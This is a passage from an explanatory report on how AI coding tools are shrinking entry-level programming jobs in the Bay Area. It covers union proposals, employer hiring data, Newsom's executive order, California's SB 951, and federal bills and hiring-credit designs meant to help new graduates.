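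Tying severance to length of service is more of a problem for juniors. Under Google's 2023 terms, someone with ten years at the company would get about 36 weeks' pay, so a manager with a fixed budget for layoffs could save money by laying off the newest people.

Other Bay Area unions have also concentrated on people who already have jobs. San José Spotlight (2026) reported that a coalition wants workers to have more control over their personal data and a say in decisions about new technology, and that San José's public unions wanted the city to guarantee it would not use AI to shrink its workforce. That guarantee could help job seekers if it protected the number of jobs, because the city would have to replace employees who left. If it only ruled out layoffs, the city could still shrink its workforce by leaving those jobs unfilled.

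Unions could also make demands on behalf of people still looking for a first job. On public construction projects in California, contractors generally have to provide one hour of apprentice work for every five hours by fully qualified tradespeople. A software union could ask for a similar ratio of junior to senior engineers, though companies would object to the cost and could avoid the rule by changing job titles or hiring elsewhere.

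### Waiting for employers to rebuild junior jobs

Altman expects new work to replace what AI takes over. In a March 2026 report on San Francisco's AI billboards, KQED quoted him telling journalists in New Delhi, "We always find new things to do." He had "no doubt" that many of the new jobs would be better. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and democracy at the University of California, Los Angeles, responded by asking, "Where are the jobs and what are they going to look like?" He said nobody could guarantee that people who lost their livelihoods would find new ones.

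Some of the new work already exists in programming, but mostly in senior roles. Altman could therefore be right about the number of jobs even if new graduates cannot get them.

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, found that entry-level jobs now require skills that employers once expected of senior staff. This makes sense if an AI agent writes the code and a person has to decide whether it is any good. But that is hard for graduates, because people have usually learned to judge code by writing a lot of it at work, with a senior engineer correcting them. Students can learn some of this through internships and open-source projects, but not all of them can find an internship or afford to work unpaid.

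A few large employers have announced more junior hiring. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. It had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. IBM's plan suggests that a company can find useful work for beginners while also using AI. The plan's effect on the wider market depends on how many beginners IBM was hiring before.

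#### Start-ups built around AI

Start-ups that build AI into their products and processes employ about 15% fewer entry-level workers than other start-ups, according to research from Harvard Business School and INSEAD, a business school based in France, reported by Burleigh (2026) in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*. New companies might be expected to design jobs for beginners who are used to working with AI, since they have no old hierarchy to protect. Instead, the share of senior employees at the AI start-ups was about 20% higher, and the share of engineers was 13% higher. These companies also had fewer managers, because their senior people mostly did specialised technical work.

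These start-ups are also smaller, so it is unclear how much they are avoiding beginners in particular. They raise about as much money as other start-ups but roughly 20% more per employee, which implies about a sixth fewer staff. If the 15% refers to the number of beginners, the difference in size could account for all of it. If it refers to beginners' share of the workforce, these companies have nearly 30% fewer beginners than other start-ups.

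The start-ups are concentrated in Silicon Valley and recruit from more prestigious universities and employers, so AI may not be the only reason they hire the people they do. The reason makes little practical difference to a Bay Area graduate. Investors value these companies as highly as other start-ups, despite their smaller teams, so other founders have a reason to copy them.

Burleigh also reported figures from Pave, which sells software for managing pay. Workers aged 21 to 25 made up 15% of staff at large public technology companies in January 2023 and 6.8% in August 2025. At large private technology companies, their share fell from 9.3% to 6.8%.

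The average age at the public companies rose by about five years, from 34.3 to 39.4, in about 2.6 years. Ageing alone would have accounted for only about half of that, so the companies must have hired older people or lost younger ones, unless the set of companies in Pave's data changed.

#### A future shortage of experienced programmers

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that companies that stop training beginners will later lack experienced staff. If he is right, employers will eventually have to start training beginners again, out of self-interest.

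However, each company has a reason to leave the training to others. Suppose a junior costs a company $50,000 more than their work is worth over the first two years, and then brings in $30,000 a year more than they cost. If the junior stays for five years, the company ends up $40,000 ahead. If a competitor hires them away after three, the company has lost $20,000 and the competitor gets an engineer it didn't pay to train. So every company could see the shortage coming and still prefer to recruit from the others.

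Some employers may also be betting that the shortage will never arrive. If agents can do senior engineers' work by 2030, companies will need fewer people with five years' experience. That bet looks less reckless than it did in 2023 because agents have improved so much. But if these employers are wrong, they won't be able to train experienced engineers quickly.

Even if employers change course, it may be too late for the class of 2026. A company that runs short of experienced engineers in 2029 can start recruiting students who graduate that year, and may prefer them to people who have spent three years in other work. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after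 about ten. Most recovered by moving to better employers, which would be harder if companies no longer wanted inexperienced people at all.

### Public policy

Governments could help beginners without first settling how much of the problem AI has caused. Fain's *No-Regrets Bets* (2026) reported that Rachel Lipson, a workforce policy researcher, wanted measures for early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), which the research organisation Equitable Growth published in November, makes a similar case for acting under uncertainty but emphasises workers whom AI displaces.

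Unemployment insurance depends on past work, so it matters whether someone is a displaced worker or a new one. Americans normally qualify if they earned enough in a recent job and lost it through no fault of their own. A graduate who has never had a job gets nothing, however long the search lasts. A paid internship may count towards the required earnings, but is often not enough.

#### The Newsom order

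Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) on 21 May, seven weeks before the San Francisco march. It told the state's labour agency to plan how to get more people into existing schemes such as Work Sharing, which is narrower than the expanded unemployment insurance that KQED described as one of the order's policy options. Work Sharing helps employers avoid layoffs, so it would not help someone who has no employer.

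Four other parts of the order could be more useful to new graduates:

- Subsidised jobs: the agency had to review programmes in which the government temporarily pays for people's employment. This could give a beginner a first job, but the review was about a safety net for displaced workers.
- Public service: Newsom wanted to expand the California Service Corps and a related careers programme, to give people work experience relevant to the careers they want. A press release from the Governor of California (2026) also mentioned "essential training for entry-level workers".
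- Training: the agency had to recommend better ways of connecting unemployed people with courses. New programmers already have training, so this might help them more with a move into another field.
- Apprenticeships: the order includes a request that universities consider adding on-the-job training to degrees, including apprenticeships that lead to jobs for recent graduates.

The last of these comes closest to what someone looking for a first programming job needs, but universities are free to decline. The order does not itself fund any jobs or create enforceable rights. The law firm Akin Gump (2026) noted in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* that the order lacks the force of law. The labour agency had until 17 November to send Newsom its reviews of subsidised jobs, public service and training. Even if it met the deadline, a graduate would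 have had to wait for the state to act on the reviews.

#### Counting people who were never hired

The order also led to a public tracker of AI's effects on employment. According to UCLA's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026), the first results showed no statewide surge in layoffs among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. But the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* sorts people who claim unemployment insurance by their most recent job, so graduates who have never had a job do not appear in it. A collapse in entry-level hiring might not show up in the tracker.

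California's legislators came close to filling this gap. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that policymakers lacked reliable data on when AI contributes to hiring freezes and layoffs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, had told KQED that the state needed data on both. Earlier versions of a bill by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, listed in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. Later versions added a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to do so.

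Legislators removed this duty before Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must describe AI's role only when they announce a mass layoff, relocation or closure that AI substantially caused. The state's employment department must report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and may recommend requiring notice of hiring freezes.

Even the stricter version would have left out much of the problem. The final text defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position. Cutting a company's junior intake from 40 to 20 would not meet that definition. Although better data would not give anyone a job, it could show whether AI is causing the problem, and so whether a measure aimed at AI is likely to work.

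Newsom signed several other workplace laws that day, most of which protect people who already have jobs. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), these laws stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and ban workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. One law reaches people before their first job by requiring public colleges and universities to create AI training for students.

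#### The economists' statement

Between the San Francisco march and the Google rally, almost 200 economists and technology leaders published a statement called "We Must Act Now". The group included 15 Nobel laureates, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the Stanford payroll study. They warned of large-scale job losses but also mentioned possible gains in living standards. *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026) quotes their call to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

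The statement's call for "incentives" is too general to directly help someone looking for work. It could mean a subsidy for training beginners or a tax change unrelated to them. The statement may still help politically, because executives at AI companies signed it, which makes concern about jobs harder to dismiss as hostility to technology.

#### Bills in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill in October to expand unemployment insurance. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The national rate was last that high in the summer of 2020. A slump confined to junior programmers would not come close to triggering the extension, because they are a small part of the workforce.

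The bill would also cover more kinds of workers. If these include people with no previous wages, new graduates could afford to search for longer, which might save some from taking a job unrelated to their degree. They would still need an employer to offer them a programming job.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities, to be paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Among the supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Al Sharpton said the money would support paid work that leads to a credential. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said the policies would help people "just starting out" as well as those who lose jobs in mid-career. Paid work with a credential would help graduates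 more than another course because it would give them both an income and evidence of experience.

A third proposal would give tax credits to companies that train and hire workers for AI-related jobs. Representative Sam Liccardo of San José backs the plan, which ABC7 San Francisco reported in June in *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). The credit could offset the cost of training a junior programmer who may later leave for a competitor.

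The cost of a hiring credit depends heavily on its design. Suppose a company would hire 40 juniors a year without a credit and 50 with a credit of $10,000 per hire.

| Who earns the credit | Credits paid | Total cost | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every junior hire | 50 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Only hires above the previous year's 40 | 10 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The second design is far cheaper, but it pays nothing to a company that would cut its junior hiring from 40 to 20, a cut the credit could have prevented. Either design could also reward companies for replacing older programmers with beginners, or for giving existing jobs a junior title.

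Sweden tried a broad version of this policy when it cut the payroll tax that employers pay for workers aged 26 or under from 31% to about 15%. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points. This is good evidence that employers will hire more young people when employing them costs less. A subsidy may not work as well for programmers, because their salaries are high and a coding agent may do their tasks for a small fraction of the cost.
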